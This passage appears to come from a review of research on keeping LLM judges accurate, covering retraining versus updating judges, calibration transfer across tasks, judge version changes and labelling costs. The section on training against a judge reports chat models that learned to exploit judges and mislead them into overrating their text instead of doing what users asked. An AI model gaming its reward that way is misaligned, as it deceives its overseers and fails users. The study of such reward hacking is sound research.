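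Comparing the old and new judges on the same newer answers is a better test of whether the training data was out of date. The new judge did better in all nine combinations of model and training method, by an average of 4.1 points. The gain was 0.3 to 2.0 points with SFT, 4.3 to 7.0 with DPO, and 4.0 to 7.6 with both losses. On older answers, the new judges were 1.1 points worse on average, so their advantage on newer answers wasn't just because newer answers make better training data.

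Singh and colleagues also write that larger judges gain more from new data under DPO. However, the 7.6-point gain they report for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge is actually the result for the smaller Ministral-8B trained with both losses. With DPO alone, the Mistral judge gained 4.4 points, Ministral-8B gained 4.3 and Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.0.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on newer answers, and training on newer answers added 1.3 to 4.4 points. The study reports consistent accuracy but not order consistency, so it isn't clear whether the old judges changed their verdicts more often when the answer order was swapped or made the same mistake in both orders more often. It also includes no judge trained with reinforcement learning.

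### New questions

New questions reduced the judges' accuracy more than new models did. Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on fresh answers to questions from the training set, for comparison with unseen questions. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 cases, by an average of 2.5 points with SFT, 5.8 with DPO and 6.3 with both losses. The largest fall was from 81.3% to 71.1%, for the Mistral judge trained on newer answers with both losses.

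The untrained models did almost equally well on both sets of questions, so this gap comes from training. The judges probably learned the solutions to particular problems as well as a more general ability to judge. Scores dropped least for judges trained with SFT, but those judges had also improved least from training. Even on unseen questions, judges trained with both losses beat them by at least 10 points.

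### Updating a judge or training it afresh

A developer could update an old judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues gave each DPO judge one more pass over pairs from newer models. This took about 1,000 updates, compared with 2,800 for training a new judge. The table shows consistent accuracy on newer answers to unseen questions.

| Judge | Old judge | Old judge, updated | New judge |
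|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.94% | 37.22% | 40.91% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.86% | 54.84% | 59.15% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.36% | 66.08% | 69.73% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that updating a judge removes most of the advantage of training afresh. Their text says the chart shows the remaining gap, but it appears to show the gain from updating, which is near zero for two judges. Calculated from the raw scores, the remaining gap is 3.7, 4.3 and 3.7 points. After updating, Ministral and Mistral also scored 1.1 and 1.7 points lower on older answers.

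The comparison somewhat favors the new judges, because they made three passes over the newer pairs. Letting the updated judges move further from their starting point helped Llama, which reached 38.41%, but left the other two less accurate than before the update.

### From reasoning to chat and summaries

J4R's training pairs came from mathematics and reading comprehension, but it also improved in other subjects. On three parts of PPE with about 2,500 pairs each, consistent accuracy rose by 7.1 points in mathematics, 5.0 in science and 3.8 in programming. On JudgeBench, it rose by 9.7 points on knowledge questions and 8.2 on reasoning problems, but fell by 1.8 points, or one pair, in mathematics.

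Xu and colleagues also tested J4R outside reasoning, on HHH (helpfulness and safety), LFQA (long answers to open questions) and InstruSum (summaries).

| Judge | HHH | LFQA | InstruSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassJudger-7B, before | 83.26% | 70.00% | 64.23% |
| CompassJudger-7B, after | 77.83% | 67.69% | 66.91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 72.40% | 50.77% | 51.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 76.47% | 62.69% | 60.83% |

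The same training made CompassJudger worse on two of the three test sets and improved Qwen on all three. CompassJudger had already learned to judge chat and could lose some of that skill, while Qwen, a general model, had more to gain. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 221, 260 and 411 pairs, so CompassJudger's losses amount to about 12 and 6 pairs. It still judged better than Qwen on every set.

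Xu and colleagues don't report order consistency on these sets after training, so J4R doesn't show whether a judge that learned to ignore order in mathematics also ignores it in chat.

### Moving a correction to another task

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted on 24 labelled answers from one task works on another. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from arithmetic to summarization. The corrections included temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which has a second adjustable number that can push all the probabilities up or down.

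The table covers 448 transfers with eight small judges. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement.

| Correction | Labels used to fit it | Change in Brier score | Transfers that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

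Refitting on 16 labels helped Platt scaling a great deal and temperature scaling only a little. This supports refitting, but it also shows that a simple enough correction can still work when the task changes.

However, the judges were so overconfident that the simple correction, which moves probabilities towards 0.5, would help on almost any task. Their average Brier score was 0.414 before correction, while always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. Even after refitting, the temperature-scaled judges reached only about 0.243.

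Four stronger judges, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, had better probabilities before any correction. For them, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers, while refitting on the new task still helped on average. Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in answer accuracy between two tasks predicts harm. The correlation was only 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. A developer therefore needs labels from the new task to find out whether an old correction still works.

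*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* reports a more successful transfer, though by a weaker test. The study fitted a correction for each judge on 32 conversations between people and applied it to customer-service calls, most of them with AI agents. For overall success, the average distance between different judges' scores fell from 1.44 points to 0.29. The correction put the judges on a shared scale but did not make them better at judging the new calls, and most could barely tell which of two calls had gone better.

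### Replacing the judge itself

A judge model can stay frozen only until its developer retires it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open-weight judges rated the same machine-learning research proposals. Among the top 30% of proposals, 37% of the selection changed between Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, 39% between Gemma 3 and 4, and 59% between Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Some of this turnover would occur even if the old version rated the proposals again, because its output is partly random.

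An increasing map between the two versions' scores could correct the average, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores had shifted. The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score, so a correction could do little to tell them apart. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its scores on code reviews still separated good work from bad.

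Zhang and Yang suggest checking a new version of a judge with about 200 calls on a set of anchor items. If nearly all the scores are the same, the developer shouldn't use the new judge for that task. If the ranking has changed by more than random variation would explain, the developer needs to rescore the old items. A correction is enough only if the scores have shifted but the ranking has stayed the same.

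A newer or larger judge model may not be more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared neighbouring model sizes or releases in 18 tests. Only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B.

### When a model trains against the judge

Calibration is harder to maintain when a judge supplies rewards for training another model, because the training changes the answers being judged. The model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, including answers that exploit the judge's mistakes.

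Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. They trained some judges with SFT to give a score directly, and others to reason first, using SFT on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning followed by GRPO. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training chat models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results.

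Chat models trained with judges that didn't reason came close to their judge's top score. Their scores from the gold standard rose at first and then fell, which shows that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges, the gold standard's scores kept rising too.

However, those high scores didn't reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the models and found that it had learned to mislead judges into overrating its text instead of doing what users asked. The gold-standard judge kept overrating these answers after several changes to its prompt. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also preferred this 8-billion-parameter model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's on about 90% of a benchmark's creative-writing prompts.

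A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set was a poor guide to how well it would work when models were trained against it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, but had rubrics from the gold standard, agreed with the gold standard at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897, while a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached only 0.859. Yet the gold standard's scores fell for models trained against the larger judge and rose for those trained against the smaller one. Its scores also fell for models trained against reasoning judges that hadn't been trained on its reasoning. Copying that reasoning may have taught judges the gold standard's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

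Neither kind of calibration is likely to solve this. A correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the highest-scoring answer on top, and a misleading answer can win whichever answer is shown first. The experiment with pairwise judges had the same outcome. A developer would probably need people to check the model's answers during training and add new labels as its behaviour changes.

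### What upkeep costs

Refitting a correction takes the fewest labels. Afrin and Shihab used 16, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* recommends 32 anchors, and *Quantiles, Not Points* found little benefit beyond about 200. J4R used about 10,000 pairs, and Singh and colleagues used 70,000. Those pairs were easy to label because a program could check the answers, but people would have to label pairs for questions of taste.

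Training also takes far more computing. Liu and colleagues needed about ten hours on eight A100 GPUs for one pass of SFT, or about 80 GPU-hours. Every 100 steps of GRPO took about 640 GPU-hours, and their best judges needed 100 to 200 steps. GRPO helped mostly by making the judges follow the output format more reliably.

Retraining a judge also means that its scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. The judges that Singh and colleagues trained on newer answers were nearly as accurate on older ones, but two judges with the same accuracy can disagree about many individual pairs. To compare new results with old ones, a developer has to keep the old answers, score them again with the retrained judge, and refit any correction made for the previous judge. If the developer refits only the correction and leaves the judge unchanged, they can apply the new correction to the stored scores.

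None of these studies tests trained and corrected judges on the same change in answers or task with the same number of labels. Singh and colleagues compare training methods, and Afrin and Shihab compare corrections. A fair test would start with one judge after supervised training, move it to newer answers or a different task, and use 100, 1,000 or 10,000 labels for either a correction or further training. It would measure accuracy and order consistency as well as distance from human scores. With 100 labels the correction would probably bring scores closer to human ones, and with 10,000 further training should also improve the verdicts. The existing results don't show how many labels are needed before further training works better than a correction.
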